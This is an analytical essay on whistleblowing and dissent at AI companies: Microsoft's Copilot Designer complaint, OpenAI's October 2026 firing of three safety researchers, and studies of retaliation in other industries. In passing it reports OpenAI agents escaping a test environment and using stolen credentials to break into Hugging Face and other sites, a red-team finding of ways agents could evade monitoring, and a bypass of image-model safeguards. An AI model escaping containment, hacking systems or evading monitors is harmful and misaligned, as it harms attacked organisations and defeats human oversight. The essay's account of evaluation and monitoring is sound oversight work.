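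Anthropic could not have dismissed Coxon, who had already left. Punishing Hubinger and Marks would have harmed the company, which presents itself as the developer most concerned with safety and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Dismissing the leader of its alignment research for agreeing that AI is dangerous would have damaged its reputation for concern about safety far more than his posts did.

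An outsider can conclude little from a company's decision not to punish staff for posts like these, as an example with invented probabilities shows. In the example, a company is equally likely to be open, meaning that it tolerates all honest dissent, or selective, meaning that it tolerates only dissent that suits it. An open company might leave staff alone after such posts 95% of the time, and a selective one 90% of the time. Seeing no punishment then raises the chance that the company is open from 50% to only 51%. The evidence would be stronger if an employee revealed that the company had skipped a promised test just before a launch. If an open company would tolerate this 80% of the time and a selective one 10%, seeing no punishment would raise the chance to 89%.

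Hubinger's comment about the missing plan is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. It concerned his own employer and field, and might well have disturbed a prospective investor. If a selective company would leave such a comment unpunished 60% of the time and an open one 90%, the chance that Anthropic is open rises from 50% to 60%.

The episode suggests that tolerating dissent can do a company little harm. A former employee's warning drew more than 100 million views, and two team leaders confirmed part of it, but Anthropic still went public, at an offer price of $83 a share according to EconoTimes. Anthropic also kept two researchers whom its competitors would have been glad to hire. Outsiders now have more reason to believe Hubinger or Marks when they say that a risk is under control, because both have shown that they will also say when it is not.

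### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, had been testing Microsoft's Copilot Designer, an image generator based on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, in his own time. In December 2023 he reported to Microsoft that he had found a way around the model's safeguards. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he published a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Jones said Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter immediately, and that he did.

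He then went to people Microsoft could not easily forbid him to contact. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft is based. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. According to Longterm Wiki, he told the FTC that the tool was producing harmful content, including sexualised violence and images of minors. He wanted Microsoft to take it off the market until it had better safeguards.

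Microsoft and OpenAI disputed that the method he first reported got past their filters. Microsoft also said it had good internal channels for such concerns. Yet within days of his letter to the FTC, it blocked several of the prompts he had complained about. The company may have already planned to do this, but the timing suggests that it acted because of the publicity, after three months of internal reports had not led it to block them.

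Jones still worked at Microsoft when he wrote to the FTC. The company had not suspended or dismissed him, but it had tried to control where he spoke and, in his view, had done too little about the fault. Jones deleted the letter he had posted on LinkedIn when Microsoft ordered him to, but some weeks later he had a larger audience and was also complaining that the company's lawyers had tried to silence him. Suspending him would have achieved even less than suspending Lemoine did, because anyone could open Copilot Designer and repeat his tests.

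His route from internal report to regulator seems to be common. A journalist who covered Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance wrote in Transformer that almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with had first tried an official channel and failed. Journalists rarely meet the people whose complaints a company resolved, so this does not show that internal channels usually fail. But it does mean that a company often has a chance to deal with a complaint before a reporter hears of it, as Microsoft did for about three months.

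## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three called the stated reasons pretexts. Two of them said the company had objected to how they dealt with outside safety organisations, at a time when it was promising those organisations more access. In September, two team leaders at Anthropic had publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning and kept their jobs.

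### The break-ins and the promise of access

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. Chan reported that they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information they needed for a task. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) states that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Over the next two months the public learned of further incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian health insurance site and US government websites. In the week of the dismissals OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to activity by its agents.

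OpenAI had let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the Hugging Face attack. According to Nolan, they had six days, which critics complained was too little. METR's detailed report, published in late August, itself described the investigation as "brief".

On 12 September Sam Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord at the White House in which AI developers promised, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the promises "morally binding". OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days later, by Koch's count. The same week, California's attorney general issued a subpoena to OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents, and news broke that the FTC was investigating safety practices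 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Tomek Korbak

Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI to work on chain-of-thought monitorability. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, reads it for signs that the model is about to break a rule. This works only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing. In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Korbak had worked on finding out why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra-class models. He was also METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

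By his account, OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason OpenAI gave him, and only orally, was the way he had communicated with METR. He says nobody told him which messages were the problem.

Korbak replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. This does not fully answer OpenAI's complaint, which by his account was about how he communicated, not the contact itself. An employee can do an assigned job through a channel or with a document that the employer has not approved. The letter addresses the complaint more directly. It describes the investigation as unprecedented and says Korbak "made every effort" to follow the company's policies as they then stood.

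### Jasmine Wang

Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, later led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter adopted in July.

She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT failed to do so, and she could not remove it herself. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own without labeling them. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

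Most of this should be easy to check, because a company normally keeps IT requests and records of who opened which message. A snooping employee would be unlikely to report herself, unless she expected the records to expose her anyway. But her account explains only one email, and OpenAI says the violations were repeated. If the records show that she opened many of the executive's messages over several weeks, it would be hard to believe she did so by accident.

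### Mikita Balesni

In 2023 Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. At OpenAI he worked on alignment evaluations and monitorability, and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He was also trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models monitorable. A company that does this alone may fall behind a competitor that doesn't, so the commitment is much more useful if several companies make it.

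Balesni wrote on X that, in his exit call, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and denied ever sharing any. According to the letter, he coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

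Leopold Aschenbrenner said much the same in 2024 about the document OpenAI accused him of leaking. In both cases the author decided what was sensitive and the company later disagreed. Balesni's position is stronger if executives knew what he was sending. But the letter mentions only an "understanding" that senior people supported the work, and they could have supported its aim without approving a particular document.

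The reason Wang gives involves no outsider, although early press reports treated the three as participants in a single leak to a safety organisation. The three also denied being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to agree limits on such designs with other companies.

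### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's public account has been fairly consistent. When the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also cited policies on "accessing" information, which would cover Wang's case. On 9 October it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), it added that the investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed.

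OpenAI gave individual reporters a little more detail. It told NPR that the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

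OpenAI also denied that the dismissals were connected with dissent. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it said, and it praised the three for their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". The denial covers the company's whole history, so it contradicts Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal, which Transformer reported in 2024. It is also narrow, since a company could honestly make it while punishing people for raising the same concerns with someone outside.

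OpenAI mentioned only one violation to Korbak, which is odd if it had found several by each researcher. Lawyers often advise employers to keep dismissal meetings short, and a company in California does not have to give a reason. But this leaves Korbak unable to respond to any other accusations. The three researchers make the same complaint in the letter about a rumour inside OpenAI that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They say nobody ever raised it with them. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

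OpenAI has not publicly said which documents or messages it objects to, who received them or which policies they violated. The most specific detail came from Bloomberg, which, according to Nolan, reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers have not published the messages, the rules in force at the time or any manager's approval. Both sides have good reason for this, since the evidence may be confidential and the researchers presumably still owe the company secrecy.

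An independent lawyer could get around this by reading the messages and reporting only whether they broke a rule that existed when the researchers sent them. The Safety and Security Committee, one of three oversight bodies the researchers addressed their letter to, could do the same.

### The case for dismissal

A description of how OpenAI trains or runs its models could save a competitor months of work. Balesni's project required discussing model designs with people outside the company, possibly including competitors' staff. Someone who removes the sensitive details from a document may not know what the recipient could deduce from the rest.

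The Hugging Face attack also made some information more dangerous, because an account of how the agents got out and what OpenAI's monitors failed to detect would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack or evade the same monitors. Evaluators need this information, but they are small organisations whose computers may be easier to break into than OpenAI's, so it is reasonable for the company to control what they hold and how they receive it.

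Fairness to other staff is another reason to apply the rule equally. If OpenAI dismissed an infrastructure engineer for sending a friend at a university a diagram of its computing clusters, but kept a safety researcher who sent the same diagram to an evaluator without approval, it would be enforcing the rule according to motive. Motives are hard to verify, and other employees would soon learn to describe leaks as safety matters. California law does not protect disclosures to evaluators, so OpenAI had no legal duty to make an exception.

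Evaluators themselves may benefit from strict enforcement of confidentiality rules. Executives can share more confidential material with METR if they trust that it will be passed on only through agreed channels. If they think any conversation could lead to a leak, they will want lawyers in every meeting.

These are good reasons to have a rule and to punish serious breaches of it, but they are less convincing as reasons to dismiss someone without a warning, which is what the three say happened to them. OpenAI could have reprimanded Korbak, given him written instructions or appointed another contact for METR. Dismissal would be proportionate if he had knowingly sent METR something the company had told him to withhold, or if he had ignored an earlier warning, but OpenAI has not publicly alleged either.

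### Rules written during the investigation

The researchers' main defence is that there were no settled rules to follow. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had never before invited outsiders to investigate such an attack, and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They added that if behaviour that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is".

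OpenAI says its policies were clear, and both statements could be true. A company can have a clear general policy against sharing confidential information without approval, but no clear procedure for deciding what an investigator may see. Suppose METR asks on the third day of a six-day investigation why some records are missing. The company's technical contact can explain in ten minutes, but only by describing how its servers are arranged. If he answers at once, the company may later conclude that he was careless. If he asks the legal department first and waits two days for an answer, a third of the investigation is gone, and METR may conclude that the company is hiding something.

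Someone whose job is to talk to outsiders is also much more likely than a colleague to break a vague rule by accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that each message to an outsider has a 0.5% chance of containing something the company later decides was prohibited. A researcher who sends 400 messages has an 87% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰) and a 59% chance of two or more. For a colleague who sends ten, the chances are 5% and about 0.1%. OpenAI's statement that the three violated policies "more than once" would therefore be damaging evidence against most employees, but much weaker against someone whose job was to talk to METR all day.

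The arithmetic does not excuse a deliberate breach, or even a single breach if it was serious enough. The argument about unfinished rules does not help Wang either. OpenAI had presumably decided long before the summer that staff should not read executives' email, and her defence is instead that she had legitimate access and clicked by accident.

### From private letter to public dispute

Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have described a suspension before the dismissals. Korbak left the building straight from a meeting. OpenAI has said that it investigated first, but not whether it interviewed the three. A short paid suspension would have kept them away from sensitive files while someone put the allegations to them, and given Wang a chance to point to her requests to IT. It might also have delayed press coverage, though somebody had evidently decided to talk to the Journal.

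| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals and OpenAI's reason for them |
| By 7 October | The researchers' recommendations reach OpenAI |
| 7 October | An unnamed research leader tells staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agrees with the recommendations |
| 8 October | The researchers publish their letter and individual accounts |
| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals in public |

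The researchers said they had not told the press about their dismissals and would have preferred to avoid publicity. They spoke after about a week, which fits the expectation that dismissed employees speak soon. But the formula for the expected cost of speaking out omits the harm that staying silent could have done them. OpenAI had told a national newspaper that they could not be trusted with sensitive information, which would matter more than almost anything else to a competitor or evaluator considering hiring them. The accusation therefore gave them a reason to respond publicly.

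The researchers disclosed little that looks like a trade secret. Most of the four-page letter is their defence and three recommendations: that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations. They wanted the company to circulate the letter widely among staff. They neither threatened to sue nor asked for their jobs back, as Devin Kim had done at xAI.

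The dismissals drew attention to the three employees' memo, which asked for clearer rules on talking to evaluators and would probably not have made the news otherwise. The Associated Press, Agence France-Presse and NPR all covered it, and OpenAI had to state publicly that it agreed with the recommendations.

### Reactions from staff, Congress and the AI Whistleblower Initiative

Wang thought the message to remaining staff was that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She urged former colleagues to take a stand. Forlini described continuing controversy among employees. Most of the public evidence that employees were afraid comes from the three researchers, who had friends at the company but no longer worked there and had a personal interest in the matter. The research leader's memo suggests that OpenAI's managers at least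 saw a need to reassure staff.

Within days, before the researchers had said anything, Congressman Greg Casar called the dismissals "outrageous", wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", and promised to send the company a demand for transparency. From what is known of the three cases, "whistleblowing" may be the wrong word, because none of the researchers says that OpenAI dismissed them for reporting wrongdoing to an outsider. Korbak was talking to METR because OpenAI had asked him to, and Balesni says executives knew about his project. If their accounts are right, OpenAI punished them for doing their ordinary work in a way it had previously accepted.

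Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, wrote his article with Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Amber Scorah, who also supports whistleblowers. They argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and had then dismissed people for doing so. They saw this as proof that voluntary commitments are inadequate, because a company that polices itself can choose what to share and what to hide. To support this, they cited how slowly OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-ins. The company kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

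The criticism of OpenAI's disclosures is well supported, and Altman admitted that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. The charge of hypocrisy over the dismissals is weaker. A bank can let examiners see its books and, without hypocrisy, dismiss a clerk who gives them a customer's file without permission. Whether OpenAI's case is similar depends on the messages, which nobody has published. Koch and his co-authors have a stronger case when they say that the public has only the company's account.

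METR might know more than anyone else outside OpenAI about whether Korbak's conduct was unusual, but it declined to comment to NPR. It had good reason to be careful, since it depends on OpenAI for access and any comment on his messages could have revealed confidential information or seemed to take a side.

### Whether OpenAI shut the evaluators out

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". The company replied on 9 October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors. Later events mostly support the company on whether it would end its work with METR.

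On 22 October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), a critical report on OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents as of 21 July. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had tested the system for three weeks with deep access and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI said it now monitors all such runs, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

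The report describes the system as it was in July, so OpenAI had probably granted this access well before the dismissals. Its publication shows that METR could still criticise the company in detail three weeks after the dismissals, but not that OpenAI was still giving it anything new. The testers found gaps in the monitoring of systems whose agents had already attacked other organisations, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. The public would lose this kind of scrutiny if staff became afraid to help evaluators.

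The stronger evidence came in mid-November, when OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. By Korbak's account, his dealings with METR had led to his dismissal, and Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research. The agreements are hard to reconcile with a plan to use the dismissals as an excuse for cutting METR off. OpenAI may always have meant to keep its promise, or the letter and the press coverage may have made it too embarrassing to retreat.

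The fear of narrower access is harder to settle. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have access like that of Anthropic employees, and the company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Whether OpenAI's terms are stricter in practice depends on how it defines each scope and how often it redacts.

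An assessor with a contract still relies on employees to explain what a log means, or to mention a test it didn't think to ask about. The researchers wanted OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess". OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations but does not appear to have published such rules. Until staff have them, the next METR contact at OpenAI will have to decide how much to say, knowing what Korbak says happened to him.

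## What studies of whistleblowing in other industries found

Few AI employees have dissented in public, and each case has its own explanation. Researchers studying other industries have had larger samples, including fraud lawsuits, safety complaints from ordinary workplaces and surveys of bank staff. Some have also run laboratory games in which participants played for money. These studies provide better evidence on how fear affects whether people report than on how it affects where they take the report.

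### How often employers retaliate

Estimates of retaliation range from about a fifth of whistleblowers to more than four fifths, mainly because researchers count different people.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, excluded those dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that did not come out through the company's own management or board. The method misses people whose warnings never left the company. The researchers did not count Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, because they credited a Wall Street Journal article with starting the scandal.

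The whistleblowers stayed anonymous in ten of the 27 employee cases. In 14 of the other 17 (82%), they said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Jim Alderson, who reported the hospital company Quorum, won $70 million but lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of Time but still said he wouldn't do it again.

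These people had exposed large frauds at large companies, so their employers had unusually strong reasons to be angry. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos studied a broader group of up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. This law lets individuals sue companies for defrauding the US government and keep part of the money recovered. The employer fired the whistleblower in over a third of cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6%.

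According to the CFA Institute, the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey found that 45% of the American workers surveyed had seen wrongdoing. Of those, 65% had reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation.

| Source | Whom it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named cases of employees who exposed a major fraud | 82% lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed |
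| Dey and colleagues | People who sued over fraud against the government | Over a third were fired |
| CFA Institute, on the 2011 survey | Workers who reported any wrongdoing | 22% said they faced retaliation |

An AI researcher who tells a manager about a broken rule is like the people in the bottom row, while someone who exposes a scandal just before a share offering is closer to those in the top row.

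The survey also shows that a modest rate of retaliation can keep many workers quiet. Out of 1,000 workers, about 290 reported wrongdoing, and 64 of them said they had suffered retaliation for it. About 160 saw wrongdoing and didn't report it. Of these, 46%, or about 72 people, gave fear of retaliation as a reason, slightly more than the number who said they had suffered it.

### Retaliation and the move outside

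Punishing an employee for an internal report may keep the matter within the company or lead to an external report. Several studies have found that retaliation and external reporting tend to occur together, but this does not show which causes the other.

For *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), Rothschild and Miethe surveyed and interviewed American whistleblowers and employees who had seen misconduct and said nothing. They found that retaliation was most certain and most severe when the misconduct was significant and part of how the organisation made its money. No method of disclosure protected the whistleblower. Many did not see themselves as people who resist authority until the dispute was under way. Martin and Rifkin, who have written about dissent inside bureaucracies, cite Rothschild and Miethe for treating whistleblowing as political resistance. If that is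 right, retaliation can turn an employee with one complaint into an opponent of the company.

The sample consisted of self-identified whistleblowers, and those a company had treated badly were probably more willing to take part. People whose managers fixed the problem within a week may never have thought of themselves as whistleblowers.

In the meta-analysis *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people in total. They concluded that features of the situation predicted retaliation better than the whistleblower's personal characteristics did. A company is therefore unlikely to avoid these disputes by screening out troublemakers when it hires. But pooled correlations, even from a sample this large, do not show that these features cause retaliation.

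*Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* found that retaliation damaged both men's and women's relations with their supervisors. Women who had suffered more retaliation were also more likely to blow the whistle again through external channels, but there was no such link for men. This is some of the most direct evidence that retaliation can lead people to take complaints outside their organization. A second study would need to find the same difference between the sexes before much could be concluded from it.

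Fear of retaliation before it happens seems to have the opposite effect. *The effects of retaliation on whistleblowing intentions in China banking industry* (2020) reported a survey of 471 employees at nine organisations. It compared fear of retaliation with ethical outlook, professional identity and trust in the supervisor, and found that fear was the dominant predictor of external whistleblowing but not of internal whistleblowing. The two results are compatible, because the threat may keep an employee who still has something to lose from going outside the company, while one who has already been punished has less reason to hold back. This fits the expectation that suspension restrains people only as long as they hope to return.

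The Chinese survey asked what people intended to do, and many researchers doubt that such answers predict behaviour. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that personal and situational factors were more strongly related to intentions than to actual whistleblowing. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, objected that scholars kept repeating the doubt without testing it. The doubt is still reasonable, because writing to a regulator is harder than saying in a survey that you would.

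There are at least three ways in which retaliation and external reporting could come to occur together:

- The company punishes an employee for an internal report, and the employee then goes outside.
- The employee goes outside first, and the company punishes that more harshly than it would have punished an internal complaint.
- The wrongdoing is serious, which makes employees more willing to go outside and managers more eager to punish them.

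The seriousness of the wrongdoing can by itself produce a strong correlation between external reporting and retaliation. Imagine 100 employees who report serious wrongdoing and 100 who report something minor. In the serious cases, 60% report outside the company, and the company punishes 50% whether or not they did so. In the minor cases, both figures are 10%. The company then punishes 31 of the 70 people who went outside (44%) and 29 of the 130 who did not (22%). External reporters are punished twice as often, although neither event affected the other.

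To separate these explanations, researchers need to know which event came first, and a survey that asks about both afterwards may not reveal the order. There are few cases at AI companies, but their dates are mostly known. Blake Lemoine went to outsiders, Google suspended him, and he then published the transcript, so a survey could have counted his case as evidence for either explanation.

The fraud cases have the same ambiguity. Five of the 17 involved a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had dismissed these employees for raising the fraud internally or the employees had exposed it in revenge for being dismissed. They listed vengeance as a possible motive in three cases. The distinction matters less to a company deciding whether to dismiss a dissenter than to a court, because in both versions the dismissal comes before the public disclosure.

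Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only half of the people who sued under the False Claims Act had reported internally before they went to the authorities. Internal reporting was less common at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Employees apparently skip an internal report when they expect it to go badly. The law also offers whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, so some of them may have had a financial reason to hurry.

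### When losing a job costs less

Researchers can't dismiss people at random to see what they do. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found a substitute in unemployment benefits, which American states set at different levels and raise at different times. This is a natural experiment, meaning that events outside the researchers' control changed conditions for some people and not for others. The reasoning has five steps:

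1. Dismissal is one of the costliest forms of retaliation. When a state raises unemployment benefits by a large amount, losing a job there costs less than before.
2. The regulator for workplace safety keeps a record of complaints from employees, so the researchers can count them at each facility.
3. They look at whether complaints rise when benefits do. If complaints in one state go from 50 to 58 per 1,000 facilities after an increase, while a similar state without one goes from 50 to 52, the increase in benefits accounts for six of the extra eight. (These figures are invented.)
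4. They check what the regulator then found. Violations and penalties went up as well, so many of the additional complaints had merit.
5. They check where the effect is largest. It was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where staff had more reason to expect retaliation.

The last step matters because higher benefits could affect complaints in other ways, such as by making employees less worried about unemployment and so more willing to take risks at work. That would not explain why the effect was concentrated in the companies most likely to retaliate. An earlier version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, also ruled out that higher benefits had led to more misconduct.

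That version estimated that a law which completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This is an extrapolation, since no state's benefits replace everything a dismissed worker loses, but it is close to what the ethics survey implies. If everyone who cited fear of retaliation had reported, reports would have risen by about 25% (35% silent × 46% afraid, divided by the 65% who reported). The two estimates come from different methods and concern different kinds of wrongdoing, but both suggest that fear suppresses a substantial minority of reports and that many silent employees have other reasons.

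In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) tested whether victims report less when unemployment is high or after a sharp cut in unemployment benefits. Nobody can count the complaints that victims never make, so the researchers looked at the quality of complaints to the federal agency that handles discrimination. If victims become more afraid to complain, those with weaker evidence should drop out first, making the remaining complaints stronger on average. Complaints did get stronger, both when jobs were scarce and when benefits fell. For each additional percentage point of unemployment, the share of complaints that the agency judged to have merit rose by roughly 0.5% to 0.7%.

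The effect is small, but the method suggests that staff who submit only well-documented complaints may be too frightened to mention anything they cannot prove, even if their compliance department thinks they are just careful. For an untested AI model, the concerns they cannot prove would include most early signs of trouble.

Both studies concern people deciding whether to report to a government agency, most of whom presumably still had their jobs. The results support the idea that what people stand to lose by speaking out affects whether they do it. They don't show what employees do months into a suspension, or whether dismissed employees contact journalists.

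### Protection and false reports

Laws against retaliation also reduce what staff stand to lose by reporting, but employers worry that staff facing dismissal will file complaints to keep their jobs. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested this concern in a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Their 648 participants, nearly all students, each played one of six versions of a game. The two main versions had 120 players each.

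In each of the game's 30 rounds, the computer put players into groups of four, made up of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party. The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, which harmed the third party. The employee saw whether the employer had broken the rule and could ask the prosecutor to investigate either way. An investigation always uncovered the truth, and a guilty employer was fined 60 points. The employer could then dismiss the employee and hire a replacement. Half the employees were less productive than the replacement, so the employer had a financial reason to dismiss them. In the version with protection, the employer could not dismiss an employee who had filed a report.

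| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported a real violation | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported a real violation | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported when there was none | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported when there was none | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |

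Without whistleblower protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who had reported, even though this cost them money, and only 1% of those who had not. Protection increased reports of real violations in both groups, as intended, but it increased false reports far more, especially among employees who expected to lose their jobs.

Prosecutors then investigated less, which the game's payoffs help to explain. Compared with not investigating, a prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating if there was a violation and lost 20 if there was none. Investigating was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a violation was above two thirds. Based on the rates in the experiment, about 70% of reports were true without protection, just above the threshold, and somewhat under 60% were true with it.

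As a result, protection lowered the chance that an employer who broke the rule would be caught from about 71% to 62%, based on the combined reporting and investigation rates and assuming equal numbers of both kinds of employee. The expected fine fell from about 42 points to 37, compared with a gain of 50 from breaking the rule. Protection did not make employers follow the rule more often. When paired with a productive employee, they broke it 56% of the time with protection and about 40% of the time without it.

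Mechtenberg and colleagues ran further versions of the game to isolate the effect of false reports, and concluded that these only partly explained why prosecutors were less responsive.

The game's relevance to a real company depends on how closely the company's legal protection resembles the game's rule, which protected everyone who filed any report. California law protects people less, and a weak engineer with a year of poor evaluations would get less protection from filing a complaint than the students in the game did. The players also couldn't talk to each other, whereas a real investigator can ask a few questions before deciding whether to open a case.

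Evidence from real workplaces gives less reason to worry about false reports. Higher unemployment benefits were followed by more safety complaints, and the extra complaints led to more findings of violations and more penalties, which would not have happened if most of them had been baseless. The US Department of Labor did dismiss 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, but an employee can be right about the danger and still fail to prove retaliation.

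Legal protection alone may change little. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave staff of listed companies protection in 2002, the share of externally exposed frauds that employees brought to light fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the new protection had any effect, though they had only five employee cases from the later period. Rewards seemed to matter more. In healthcare, where fraud against the government is common and whistleblowers can claim a reward, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

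Larger rewards may not always produce more reports. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* (Collier, 2026) describes a model in which companies respond to very high rewards by telling their employees less. In the model, raising rewards beyond a certain point reduces whistleblowing because staff no longer have the information they would need. The model is theoretical, but it lends some support to the worry that AI developers would respond to a strict whistleblower law by letting fewer people see test results.

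### When silence carries no information

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) explain in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* why a lack of complaints should not reassure a regulator or a board if the person under suspicion can make a credible threat.

The model has three players. A principal, such as a regulator, wants to act against wrongdoing but cannot see it. An agent, such as a manager, may be doing something wrong. A monitor, such as an employee, knows whether the manager is doing wrong and can send the regulator an unverifiable message. The manager cannot read the message but notices when an investigator arrives.

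If a regulator investigates whenever it receives a report and never otherwise, the manager knows from any investigation who reported. The manager can therefore threaten to fire the employee if one happens. The employee says nothing, so nobody investigates and the manager never has to carry out the threat. As a result, the regulator receives as few reports from a dishonest department as from an honest one.

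A regulator learns little from employees' silence if threats keep them from reporting faults. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a department is hiding a serious fault, and that employees never report a fault that doesn't exist. If they would report a real one 60% of the time, hearing no report should lower the regulator's estimate from 50% to 29%. If threats reduce that rate to 5%, hearing no report should lower it only to 49%, though the regulator may still feel reassured.

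The solution in the model is to make investigations a less reliable sign that someone has talked. For example, the regulator could investigate after 80% of reports and also visit 30% of the departments from which it has heard nothing. A manager who has threatened to punish people after any visit must then either drop the threat or sometimes punish a loyal employee who kept quiet, which also hurts the manager. The drawback for the regulator is that it ignores some good reports and spends time on departments where nothing is wrong.

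Formal anonymity may offer whistleblowers limited protection when few people know about a fault, because their employer can guess who reported it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel made this argument, according to Mechtenberg and colleagues. If an outside assessor contacts the people who ran a test only after receiving a tip, all of them come under suspicion. Interviewing every team each month, and always asking for the raw results, makes it harder to tell whether someone has complained. Embedded assessors like those at OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore be useful to employees even when nobody has complained, if they make such interviews routine.

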